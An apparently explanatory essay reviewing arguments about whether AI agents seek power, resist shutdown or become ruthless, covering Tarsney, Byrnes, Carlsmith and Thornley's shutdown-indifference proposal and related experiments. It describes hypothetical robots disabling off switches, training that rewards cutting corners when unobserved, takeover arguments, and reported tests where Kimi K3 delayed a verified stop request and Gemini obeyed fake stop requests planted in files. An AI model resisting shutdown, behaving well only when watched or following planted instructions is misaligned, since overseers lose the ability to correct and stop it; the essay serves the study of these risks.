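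Gallow's result is a serious problem for anyone who predicts catastrophe from complete ignorance about what an AI will want. It is less relevant to an AI with an ordinary goal. The coffee robot, for example, ranks every world where the coffee arrives above every world where it doesn't. Desires that value each world independently would hardly ever have such a simple pattern, but the goals people give machines usually do. An agent with such a goal may have reasons to survive that random desires would not provide.

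### A wider range of outcomes

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, judges the thesis more favourably, partly because he defines power differently. On his definition, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of "lotteries", meaning sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Someone who can guarantee rain, guarantee sunshine or let a coin toss decide has more power over the weather than someone who can only toss the coin.

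He assumes that the agent faces a finite series of choices with at least three possible final outcomes, and that it always maximises expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. This excludes agents with incomplete preferences, which a later section covers. He also assumes that we don't know the agent's values. We consider every outcome equally likely to be the one it prefers, rule out no set of values in advance, and are practically certain that it prefers some outcomes to others.

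Tarsney proves that, under these assumptions, if one option gives the agent every lottery that another does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely, though not certain, to choose the first. If the first option extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as a supply of money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Even when the two options lead to different outcomes, the agent is still more likely to choose the larger range if swapping the names of some outcomes would place the smaller range entirely inside it.

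Tarsney applies this to survival. A dead agent can no longer affect anything, so only one lottery is open to it. A living agent could usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing, and it also has other options. This is consistent with Gallow because it covers only cases in which the agent can survive without giving anything up, and in many real decisions it can't.

The argument also assumes that sitting idle is as good for an agent as being dead, which Tarsney calls an idealisation. This assumption fails for the coffee robot with the second goal. If that robot disables its switch and then does nothing, it misses out on an authorised shutdown, which it values. In Tarsney's terms, a conditional goal of the kind Boudry recommends works because survival no longer gives the robot a strictly wider range of options.

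Tarsney then proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what an agent with unknown values will choose. A version of his example with four outcomes shows why. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An easily pleased agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, gets an expected value of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. A fussy agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, gets 1/3 from the first option and 1/2 from the second. The options offer different kinds of power, and we can't tell which the agent will choose without knowing something about its values.

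This problem shrinks for an agent that has a good chance of gaining almost complete control, because it could then bring about nearly any outcome it liked. Tarsney thinks most agents of the kind he studies would be tempted to seek such control, unless they could already expect to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. His results are much less useful for predicting what future AIs will do if they live in a world of many rivals, where none can hope for such control. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If each friend in a group ordering pizza would go along with whatever any of the others suggested, every one of them has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when they want different things and won't give way.

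### How much an agent would give up for power

Tarsney's results apply to agents whose goals we know nothing about, and he does not argue that we will know nothing about the goals of real AIs. Training might or might not give them values that make power unattractive. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that an AI would want power so much that it would accept terrible consequences for people.

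An AI could find power useful and still decline to seize it. Thorstad illustrates this with a bank robbery. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that most people find the idea of ruling the world rather unappealing.

The comparison relies on people having motives besides the goal they are pursuing. The coffee robot has no other motives, so it would rob a bank if doing so raised its chance of delivering the coffee from 0.98 to 0.99. Its lack of an evolved hunger for power would not prevent the robbery, because Thorstad is kept from robbing the bank by other motives that the robot does not have.

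## The restraints in human desire that a machine may lack

Concern for other people, fairness and the law keeps Thorstad from robbing a bank, and most people have similar motives. Optimists argue that a machine might lack human greed and ambition. The argument from missing restraints is that it might also lack the motives that keep most people from stealing.

Byrnes gives the most detailed version of this argument. He expects powerful AI to be ruthless, but he thinks pessimists like him have to explain why people, who also make plans and pursue goals, mostly aren't. He is not satisfied with the usual answer that people are too dim or unreflective to be ruthless.

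### A reward for what others would think

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with dozens of built-in rewards, including ones that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Another, Approval Reward, makes you feel good when someone you are dealing with seems pleased and bad when she seems annoyed, so you come to want her to like what you do. It is strongest when she is paying attention to you, but it spreads to similar situations, including ones in which she is absent and you only imagine what she would think. Byrnes guesses that it occurs thousands of times a day in most people.

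The imagined cases matter most for safety, as a comparison with a robot shows. An engineer presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules, and she does it secretly because the robot might otherwise come to want the button pressed. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following the rules, but to take no pride in following them.

Some invented numbers show why. The robot has 100 chances to cut a corner, and each one would save it effort worth 0.2. The engineer is watching on 60 of these occasions and gives a reward of 1 each time she sees it follow the rules. If the robot always follows them, it gets 60. If it can tell when she is watching and cuts corners the rest of the time, it gets

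60 + 40 × 0.2 = 68,

so training favours cutting corners in private. Now let the robot's reward system read its plans and subtract 0.5 whenever it decides to do something the engineer would dislike. Cutting corners in private then brings in only 60 + 40 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 48, and the robot does better by following the rules when nobody is there.

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and their results, which is not how Soares uses the word. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he says that almost every reward in AI research is of this kind. One exception is a reward for curiosity, which a system gets for encountering something new to it. He thinks human social rewards are another exception, because a person's reward system can respond, at least roughly, to thoughts that other people can't see. That would explain why someone who finds a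 wallet on an empty street can feel proud of handing it in.

Byrnes thinks institutions depend on this signal. A country can keep its police and judges mostly honest because nearly all of them, perhaps 99% by his rough estimate, take pride in following the rules and will go to some trouble to find and punish the few who don't. This would not work in a police force where everyone was waiting for a safe chance to take a bribe, and Byrnes expects a society of powerful AIs to be more like that force.

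Approval is an unreliable restraint, though, because it encourages whatever the people around you approve of. Byrnes says that nearly everyone may adopt a norm "no matter what the norm is", and some norms have required people to persecute their neighbours. A person can also change whose approval counts. One reader of his post reported replacing the person whose approval they imagined with a fictional character, and then feeling proud of selfish acts for almost the first time. This is a single anecdote, but a machine that could edit its own workings might make the same change more thoroughly.

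Byrnes thinks sociopaths have very weak Approval Reward, yet many of them still seek power. He suggests that the wish to be admired comes mainly from Approval Reward, while the wish to dominate comes from a separate drive, which may be strong in some sociopaths. A machine might have neither drive, so it would not simply be like a sociopath. But if he is right about sociopaths, removing a social motive can make a person more dangerous, even though that motive makes other people vain.

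All this is a hypothesis about the brain. Byrnes attributes the signal to a few small, hypothetical groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* he says that his "armchair hypothesizing" needs experimental data, especially maps of how neurons connect. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, list other theories, on which people follow norms because they are trying to reduce errors in their predictions, because they can share intentions with others, or because evolution gave them abilities specifically for norms. And if imagined approval counts, someone can invoke Approval Reward to explain almost anything a person does.

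The argument from missing restraints can be made without the theory, using only the weaker claim that something in people makes them care about rules and about one another even when nobody is watching, and that a machine could lack this and still be very capable.

### Wanting not to want

People also judge their own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that this ability makes someone a person. He distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires. His unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants not to take it, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. Frankfurt contrasted him with a "wanton" addict, who has the same two desires but does not care which one he acts on.

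A machine with a fixed goal would not be a wanton, because it would have second-order desires. The titanium cube machine wants to keep wanting cubes, because if it stopped it would make fewer of them. Byrnes explains that in an agent like this, second-order desires come from first-order ones. The main effect of wanting something is getting it, so if getting it is good, wanting it is good too. The machine's second-order desires therefore always support the desires they are about, and it would never be ashamed of wanting cubes.

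A person who wants sweets and wishes she didn't is judging her desire by another standard. According to Byrnes, people mostly approve of the desires that would impress their friends and idols if those people could read minds. He thinks this is why people feel that their urges and their "true" desires come from different places. The desire for sweets comes from one built-in reward, and the desire to be someone who resists them comes mostly from another, which he calls Approval Reward.

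Reflection restrains an agent only if the agent judges its desires by a standard that can go against them. Byrnes expects that an AI without such a standard would use reflection to get better at pursuing what it already wants. An AI with two goals might judge each by the other, and could even try to get rid of one, but he thinks it would more likely keep both and divide its time between them.

This also explains why people put up with changes in their values. Most adults no longer hold all the values they had at 15, and few would want to. If your friends admire people who learn and grow, you will want to learn and grow too, even if that changes what you want. An AI that wanted only to cure cancer would have the same reason as the cube machine to resist such a change. Byrnes notes, however, that Approval Reward also makes people want to impress particular people in the future, and that they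 have reason to preserve that desire.

Openness to change makes people easier to correct. Christiano, whom Byrnes quotes, says that normal people trying to help creatures that really disliked the help would try a different way of helping. An agent that cared only about the result would treat the dislike as an obstacle. But the same openness lets cults recruit people, so it is a restraint only when the new values are better than the old ones.

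### Motives for a long plan

Approval may also limit which long plans people carry out. Byrnes's example is an 18-year-old who wants to become a doctor in 15 years and signs up for a chemistry class. Take a discount factor of 0.999 per day, which means that a reward loses a tenth of 1% of its value for each day's delay. Fifteen years is about 5,475 days, so the reward of being a doctor is multiplied by

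0.999⁵⁴⁷⁵ ≈ 0.004.

For a student who plans to become a doctor, that distant reward counts for about 0.4% of its full value, and a party tonight would easily outweigh it. More patience would not fully solve the problem because, as Byrnes points out, the student has never been a doctor, so ordinary reinforcement has had no chance to strengthen the habits that lead there. Something has to motivate the student now, and he says it is almost always approval. The student feels proud of having such a plan, tells friends about it, or imagines telling them.

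The calculation supports the claim that the student needs an immediate motive, but not that the motive is approval. The student might find chemistry interesting, or enjoy picturing a saved patient. Byrnes's other example is someone saving up to buy a car in three months. At the same discount factor, the car keeps about 91% of its value over 90 days, so the thought of it could motivate the saving without pride. It is also unclear what keeps a sociopath working at a long plan. If most long plans depend on approval, one might expect people with little Approval Reward to be worse at them, but Byrnes says that sociopaths are in some ways more like the agents in AI theory, which plan for distant outcomes.

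If Byrnes is even partly right, human psychology discourages long, harmful plans that must stay secret. Someone who spent 15 years preparing to poison a city's water could hardly boast about it. Byrnes says that people distrust anyone who takes the first step of a long plan without an obvious social reward. His example is "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job to donate the money. Most people who hear of it suspect that the person really wants the perks. The practice became more common once a community formed that admired it. But violent movements can also provide admirers, so this restraint is weakest when people plan harm together.

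A machine can pursue a distant goal without admirers to encourage it along the way. Its engineers could set its discount factor at 0.999999 per day, so that an outcome 15 years away would keep more than 99% of its value. This is a difference of degree, since some people are already more patient than others. A planner would differ from people in kind if it chose its first step only for the final result, with no need to feel good about that step today.

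### Having enough, getting tired and getting bored

Some other limits on human desire don't depend on whether anyone gets hurt, so they restrain harm only by accident. The most obvious is satiation, which is why most people don't want a fourth slice of cake after eating three.

Engineers could imitate this by making each extra unit of something worth less to a machine. Byrnes mentions an agent with two goals, X and Y, that tries to maximise log X + log Y. On this scale, going from one paperclip to two is worth the same as going from a million to two million. The millionth paperclip is worth very little, so the agent has reason to turn to its other goal. But each extra paperclip still has some value, and if making more takes few enough resources, the agent will keep making them for ever.

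A ceiling on a machine's goal comes closer to satiation. A machine might want 100 paperclips and gain nothing from the 101st. Once it has made them, it may be only 99.9% sure it counted correctly, so it can still gain a little by counting again or building a better camera. A person who has eaten enough doesn't usually keep checking whether they are full, because their appetite has faded. The machine would lack this part of satiation unless its motivation faded too. A later section describes experiments on satiable goals.

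Satiation protects other people from some appetites more than others. A hungry man may stop stealing bread once he has eaten enough, but rich and powerful people often want more money and power. Satiation also limits how much people take but not what they do to get it, so someone who would be content with a small inheritance may still murder an aunt for it.

Fatigue keeps a burglar from trying every door in town and forces a tyrant to sleep. It reduces useful effort just as much, and it causes accidents, such as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel. Its main value as a restraint may be that it gives victims time to escape and colleagues time to notice that something is wrong. A machine that works through the night leaves them less time. Not tiring therefore makes a machine with a bad goal more dangerous, though it doesn't make a machine more likely to have a bad goal.

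Boredom has led people to abandon many feuds, as well as many harmless hobbies. Without it, an agent might repeat one activity forever, like the superintelligence that keeps eating the same cheesecake. But boredom can also lead people to do harm, as when teenagers with nothing to do set fire to a bin. One reader of Byrnes's post imagines an intelligent sociopath who just wants fun and finds people "some of the most complicated and interesting toys". An agent that never got bored might pursue a harmful goal for longer, but it wouldn't adopt one to relieve boredom.

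An optimist can fairly say that satiation, fatigue and boredom give people little reliable protection, so a machine without them is missing little that kept anyone safe. A lack of concern for what other people would think is harder to dismiss, because that concern, though unreliable, does respond to whether others would object.

### The argument that search is ruthless

These comparisons say what a machine might lack. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, published in February 2026, Byrnes argues that a superintelligent machine (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence) will lack restraint unless somebody makes a breakthrough. By "ruthless" he means willing to lie, cheat and steal whenever it helps, and indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies. The argument runs roughly as follows:

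1. An AI that could run an innovative company for years, or invent a new science, would have to find actions it would almost never hit on by chance. Only two ways of finding them work in practice. It can search for actions that lead to the outcomes it wants, or it can imitate people.
2. A system that imitates people inherits their restraint.
3. Imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know, so a superintelligence would have to rely on search.
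4. Search is ruthless by default, meaning that it is ruthless unless the programmers take special steps, and nobody yet knows which steps would work.
5. So a superintelligence will be ruthless unless somebody finds those steps.

Byrnes thinks the conclusion holds whether or not superintelligence comes from language models. If language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will fall short, and developers will turn to another kind of AI. If developers find a way to make them much more capable, they will do it by adding search, which will also make the models ruthless. He expects the first outcome. Either way, he thinks someone will keep trying to build superintelligence, because an AI that could do what human civilisation does would be worth a quadrillion dollars.

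The claim that there are only two ways is roughly right but oversimplified. In the discussion of his earlier post, Byrnes mentions a third, human design, such as the rules of thumb that programmers wrote into Deep Blue, but he sets it aside because it is limited by what the designers know. A more serious difficulty is that one system can combine imitation and search, as current language models do, and its character need not come from the method that supplies most of its ability. For example, a politician may owe her success to constant scheming, but a single scruple may still be enough to stop her from having a rival killed.

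In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter defend something close to the claim that imitation inherits restraint. They argue that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and they reply to six arguments that such learners might. Their basic idea is that if hardly anyone would wipe out humanity given the chance, a good imitation of a person wouldn't either.

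An AI that imitates people could still do harm short of extinction, since people lie and steal, and a system that has read about many swindlers can imitate one. Language models also learn mostly from writing, and people mostly write for readers. Much of the restraint the models learn may therefore be that of people who know others are watching, although novels and diaries also describe plenty of private guilt. An AI might also face situations no human has been in, such as being able to make a million copies of itself, and it would have no human behaviour to imitate there.

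### How far beyond human knowledge?

Byrnes supports the third premise by pointing out that people have much the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors, yet have since invented writing, science and industry with nobody to copy from. In the discussion of his post, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks models like today's could not make comparable progress in that time.

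His reason concerns learning. A model can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying a difficult branch of mathematics. Byrnes thinks it can't imitate the way Joe changes during the month, at least not well enough to work out a subject nobody has invented yet. The models in the box would also have to decide which of their new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would pile up over the centuries. To prevent this they would need some test of which ideas work, and he argues that relying on such a test brings back the pursuit of consequences.

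A commenter objects that this describes bad imitation, because people invented writing and a perfect imitation of people would invent it too. That is a good objection to any claim about imitation in principle. Byrnes replies that he is making a narrower claim, that language models have nothing like the open-ended way people keep learning.

Mathematics has since provided a partial test. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that certain zeros of the zeta function, the points where the function equals zero, all lie on one line. If true, it would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but had raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. This was a large advance, though the company said it drew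 on decades of earlier research by mathematicians.

Three months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the whole hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. That was probably more Lean code than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. Claude can't have copied the proof from its training text, because nobody had found one before.

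This counts against the third premise if the premise means language models can only rearrange what people already know. It is weaker evidence about the sealed box, because Claude had help. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he steered the work, first in a simpler setting and then in one that might allow two ideas to be combined. He also says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. People had also asked the question and built the field around it. Founding one new science after another, with no people involved, would be much harder.

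How the proof bears on Byrnes's argument also depends on where Claude got its ability. In February he wrote that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitating human text, though he granted that this was not obvious. One commenter replied that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of the models' training. Some reinforcement learning rewards a model when a program can check that its answer is right, as Lean can check a proof. Byrnes had argued in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that the more developers rely on this kind of training, the more "the positive influence of pretraining gets diluted away". Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict human text.

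If most of the ability came from imitation, then imitation can take a system further than Byrnes suggested. If most of it came from reinforcement learning, the third premise is more plausible, but language models are already getting much of their power from a method he thinks makes systems ruthless by default. We would then expect the ruthlessness to start showing. Mathematics is a poor place to look for it, because a proof checker rejects false steps and no person is in the system's way. Byrnes says he is happy for ruthless AIs to play chess and design chips, and he could say the same of proving theorems. Better evidence has to come from tasks that reward cheating, which a later section describes.

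### Does search have to be ruthless?

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Byrnes argues that search turns innocent-sounding goals into alarming ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a goal of making the human's happiness as likely as possible, which could mean drugging the human by force. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". He says that anyone who worked on reinforcement learning or planning systems before language models became dominant will recognise the pattern. A good example is the system that put a bucket over its head to avoid seeing dry tomato plants.

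A language model can usually tell what people mean, as GPT-4o did when Thorstad asked it about curing cancer. Byrnes worries that rewarding a model for visible results will train it to use this understanding to avoid getting caught.

The coffee robot gives reason to doubt that search alone makes a system ruthless. It searched in the same way under each of its goals, and it left the off switch alone once the goal gave enough weight to an authorised shutdown. Ruthlessness comes from search combined with a goal that leaves out things people care about. Byrnes can accept this, because he thinks nobody knows how to put those things into a powerful system's goal without leaving loopholes. His premise is then a claim about engineering in 2026, and a new research idea could make it false.

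People plan for consequences and still show restraint. Most would not drug a relative to cheer him up. Byrnes agrees, and says that evolution "did go out of its way" to make people less ruthless by giving them social instincts. He hopes programmers will do the same for AI. Whether ruthlessness is the default therefore depends on how a system starts out. It may well be for a system trained from scratch on visible rewards. But a language model starts out imitating people, who mostly have scruples, so it may take further training to make it ruthless.

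### Whether learned restraint would last

The optimists' best reply, suggested by a commenter on Byrnes's February post, is that a language model with a lot of added reinforcement learning might pursue consequences and still have human-like goals, because it began by imitating people. Similarly, a law student has spent two decades learning not to cheat before she learns to fight hard for clients, so she learns to win in ways that fit her scruples.

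The comparison holds only if later training leaves the model's scruples intact. A law student who went on to win every case in which she hid evidence, and never got caught, might soon lose hers. But she also has people in her life whose opinion matters to her, and if Byrnes is right, her brain keeps rewarding her for being the kind of person they admire. A language model's scruples come from text it was trained on earlier, so unless developers keep training it on good behaviour, nothing reinforces them while further training rewards it for results.

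A model that valued honesty might resist becoming less honest, just as the cube machine resists losing its desire for cubes. But if it had also learned the human tolerance for changes in one's own values, it might accept the change as a kind of growing up. That tolerance would make it easier for developers to correct the model, but it would also leave the model's values more vulnerable to corruption by careless training.

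Byrnes is much less sure about language models than about the systems he mainly studies. He doesn't know whether their apparent concern for approval will survive as they grow more powerful ("Who's right? Beats me."). He expects such models to fall short of human-level general intelligence, but admits he may be wrong.

He is considering whether engineers should build something like Approval Reward into AI, a proposal the next section discusses, but he does not offer it as a solution. He has strong concerns that it would not work in AI, though he has no proof that it couldn't. Nobody knows how to write such a reward. An AI also does not grow up with a human body, at human speed, among other people, and any of these conditions may be part of what makes the signal work in a child.

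## Which kind of motivation would be safest to build

If engineers could choose how an AI is motivated, they would not have to copy human motivation exactly, or at all. Byrnes would start from human social instincts and edit them. Carlsmith would have the AI care mainly about how it acts rather than how the world turns out. The philosopher Elliott Thornley would give it no preference about how long it keeps running.

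### Human-like social drives

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines that programmers have built a powerful AI that learns much as a human brain does, but it is ruthless, and they ask him what reward to give it instead. He would start with two human drives, Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward. Sympathy Reward makes you feel good when you think a friend is happy and bad when you think she is suffering. He would probably leave out spite. An AI without it could still stand up to a bully out of sympathy for the victims.

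An AI motivated by sympathy alone might drug people to make them happy, perhaps by strapping everyone to a table on a heroin drip. Approval Reward works against this because it makes people take pride in respecting what others want.

Byrnes's general argument for copying people is that if humans can bring about a good future, AIs that are similar enough to them can too, and if humans can't, we are doomed anyway. The argument leaves open how similar the AIs must be. As Byrnes says, some people make the future worse, so engineers would also have to know which people to copy.

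He discusses three ways the plan could fail. One is that the AI might care about the wrong things. He thinks people have built-in detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking, which lead them to care about their relatives but not about bacteria. If an AI's detectors missed people, it might be as indifferent to us as we are to bacteria. If the detectors responded too easily, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

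Another worry is that human virtue may depend on a balance of power. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would catch, so fear of being caught wouldn't restrain it. But he notices that he feels the same about lies nobody would much mind, and that he hardly cares about annoying people in public when he is sure he is right. This suggests that his honesty comes more from pride than from worry about other people's reactions. He concludes that such motives can survive a huge imbalance of power, but only if engineers set them up correctly. His evidence is mostly introspection, though, and he has never been vastly more powerful than everyone around him.

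Finally, the AI's desires about outcomes might override its virtues. An AI that wanted both to maximise bliss and to follow social norms might gradually shift the norms until they permitted the heroin drips. Byrnes answers that an AI that took pride in respecting people could notice this and object. He adds that very strong sympathy would override every other motive and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should work. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows what the right strength is.

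It is also hard to control which virtues the AI would take pride in. Suppose engineers make it want the approval of a man called Hugh. Hugh approves of honest answers, but also of answers that only seem honest, and Byrnes thinks seeming honest is easier to learn. Byrnes would rather start by making the AI dislike confusion. Someone who hates being confused may come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then take pride in being like them. His favourite design is therefore a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that studies the dangers of superintelligence and tells people what it finds. He expects even this plan to fail, but prefers it to the alternatives.

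The best objection to all this is that a drive that works in people may not work in a mind that changes much faster. Byrnes describes the problem as a dilemma. Suppose engineers teach an AI what counts as honest by labelling examples. If they never stop, new technology will eventually produce cases that they label wrongly, and the AI will learn the mistakes. If they do stop, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. Human societies face the same dilemma but have had centuries to cope with it.

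### Caring about conduct

Carlsmith, who wrote his essay shortly before joining Anthropic, doubts that safe motives have to be so human. He is replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* Carlsmith sets out roughly like this:

1. AIs built with anything like current methods will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training.
2. What such an AI wants most is a world that people would find almost worthless.
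3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and get what it wants most.
4. So a superintelligence built with these methods would take over and make the world almost worthless to people.

He has some doubts about the first premise. Evolution could not have given early humans the explicit goal of leaving as many descendants as possible, because they had no such concept. But language models learn what honesty and helpfulness are early in training, which makes it more likely that these concepts will shape their motives. Still, he thinks the drives of future AIs may well be strange. He also accepts that a superintelligence pursuing slightly wrong values as hard as it could might produce a worthless world.

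Carlsmith's main reply is that engineers don't need to build an AI whose values are good enough to pursue that hard. Even an AI with perfect values about outcomes would have a reason to take over, since it could then secure those outcomes. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and reject what he calls rogue options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. He argues that an AI could do this reliably without having exactly the right values.

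An AI with a motive about its own conduct would refuse to lie even to prevent more lies. Suppose an AI works at a car dealership where five salespeople are each about to lie to a customer about faulty brakes. If the AI falsely tells them that the manager is listening, all five will tell the truth. An outcome-directed agent that wants as few lies as possible tells this lie because it prevents five others. A conduct-directed agent rules it out because the agent itself would be lying, and considers other options, such as warning the customers.

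Carlsmith distinguishes the second agent's motive from a desire to keep its own record clean. In his example, an agent will tell five lies later unless it tells one now.

| What the agent wants | One lie now prevents five by others | One lie now prevents five of its own |
|---|---|---|
| As few lies as possible by anyone | Lies | Lies |
| As few lies as possible by itself | Doesn't lie | Lies |
| Not to lie now | Doesn't lie | Doesn't lie |

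The last column bears on whether an AI would resist shutdown. An AI that wanted to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist, because it would follow none after being shut down. An AI that considers only whether its present action follows its instructions has no such reason. The drawback is that it sometimes accepts a worse result, such as customers ignoring the warning and driving away with faulty brakes.

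Strange motives could also keep an AI safe. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty" instead of honesty. The two concepts match in every training case but differ in some others. The AI is still safe if they also match in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Similarly, image-recognition software can identify cats in new photographs even though it can be fooled by doctored pictures that would never fool a person. Using the software to search for the most catlike image possible is a harder test of its concept of a cat, because the search will favor images that the software rates too highly, even if its concept is only slightly wrong.

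Carlsmith thinks a motive about conduct is more like recognising cats than like producing the perfect cat. An honest person rules out the dishonest options and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest thing to say. This is a good reply to the argument that strange drives lead to catastrophe, because a drive can be strange without being strange in the cases that matter. But it doesn't show that those cases will go well, and Carlsmith admits several limits.

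The main problem is that an AI that badly wants an outcome may find a harmful way to get it that its rules don't cover. For example, an AI that refuses to lie might mislead people with carefully chosen truths. Engineers can't avoid this problem by building only AIs that don't care about the future, because customers will want some AIs to pursue long-term goals, such as making money over ten years.

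A rule also needs the right weight. If it has too little, the AI will break it when the stakes are high, and if it has too much, the AI may be too cautious to be useful. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) give an example of too little weight. They inserted requests to stop into records of unfinished computing tasks and gave AI models a way to check that the requests were genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine but put off stopping because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

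An AI that stops on request must also be able to tell who is making the request. In another test, Biyani and colleagues hid fake requests to stop in files that the models read, and gave the models no way to check them. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32. Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed none, but that doesn't make it safer, because it also failed to comply with nearly half of the real requests on the same set of tasks.

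Carlsmith also worries about AIs that behave well in training only to get through it, and about motives that hold in safe situations but fail the first time an AI has a real chance to seize power. Strange drives make such failures harder to predict, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on those drives in a system smarter than people. He hopes less powerful AIs, whose options people can still restrict, will help researchers find something better.

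Byrnes thinks a helpful, obedient assistant would be worse than his truth-seeking nerd. An assistant that wanted people's approval now would flatter them, and one that wanted their approval eventually might brainwash them. Carlsmith's AI is supposed to want neither kind of approval, because it considers only whether an action follows its instructions. Byrnes's objection still applies if engineers train the AI by rewarding answers that people approve of, since it might learn to want the approval.

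### Wanting less, or having no preference

Another approach is to limit what an AI wants. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A satisficing AI told to make a company profitable might stop at a modest profit and have no reason to seek more.

However, an option can be good enough and still do harm. If the coffee robot requires at least a 95% chance of delivery, it will still disable its off switch, because leaving the switch alone gives it only 90%. If it requires only 85%, disabling the switch and leaving it alone are both good enough, and the robot has no reason to choose the harmless option. Satisficing removes the pressure to go to extremes, but the AI needs some other motive to keep it from taking harmful shortcuts.

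William MacAskill and Thornley suggest making AIs averse to risk. Such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. A commenter on Byrnes's post reports that in one of MacAskill and Thornley's examples, getting a good result from a risk-averse AI takes a payment of $1.99 instead of 2% of the universe.

Byrnes replies with a case in which cooperating is also a gamble. A rival superintelligence will soon destroy everyone, including the AI, unless somebody stops it. If the AI rebels, it has a 50% chance of stopping the rival and ruling the world. If it gives people honest advice, they may not take it. Unless they are more than 50% likely to take it, the AI does better by rebelling, however much it dislikes risk. This objection is fair for such emergencies, but it doesn't show that risk aversion is useless in ordinary work.

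Thornley's other proposal deals directly with shutdown. It goes back to *The Shutdown Problem*, and he develops it in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). He wants agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens up to the moment the agent shuts down. Such an agent can prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Having no preference means that the agent would choose between them at random.

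Suppose an agent collects coins. It prefers a short run with three coins to a short run with two, but has no preference between either of these and a long run with four. Philosophers call preferences with gaps like this incomplete. A gap is different from a tie, because if the agent valued the short run with two coins and the long run equally, it would prefer the short run with three coins to the long run and always choose it.

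Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, makes an agent ignore how likely it is to shut down sooner or later. Suppose a run is equally likely to last one day or two, and the agent will earn 10 points in a short run and 30 in a long one. It can pay 2 points to raise the chance of the long run to 90%. The average score if it does nothing is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20,

and if it pays, the average is

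0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 28 = 26.

An ordinary agent would accept a slightly lower payoff to make a long run more likely. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each length. Accepting would leave it with 8 instead of 10 in a short run and 28 instead of 30 in a long one, so it declines. Hardly any human has preferences like this, since most people would give up a great deal to die in forty years rather than tomorrow. This difference from human motivation is supposed to make the machine safe.

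In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) try to train this condition into AI systems. Their method puts an agent in the same situation many times and reduces its reward for choosing a run length it has already chosen. The agent does best by choosing each length equally often and doing as well as it can within each.

They first trained agents that move around a grid collecting coins and can press a button to delay shutdown. They then trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 multiple-choice questions. Training lowered Qwen's average probability of choosing the longer runs from 99.5% to 48.7%, close to an even split. On questions about new tasks, both models almost never chose the worse of two runs of the same length.

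A harder test used 500 questions like the example with 10 and 30 points, where paying to delay shutdown raises the average score but lowers the score for each length. The models had not trained on questions that involved chances. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports these results:

| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after | Questions where paying was the likeliest answer, before and after |
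|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62%, then 30% | 59%, then 1% |
| Llama | 42%, then 23% | 53%, then 0% |

This is good evidence that the training carries over to a new kind of question, but much weaker evidence about how a powerful agent would act, because these were small models choosing from a list. A 30% chance of paying is still high for a safety measure. Llama also seems to have learned a cruder rule, since it became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for each length. POST doesn't guarantee that an agent won't build other agents that resist shutdown, though exact copies would share its lack of preference.

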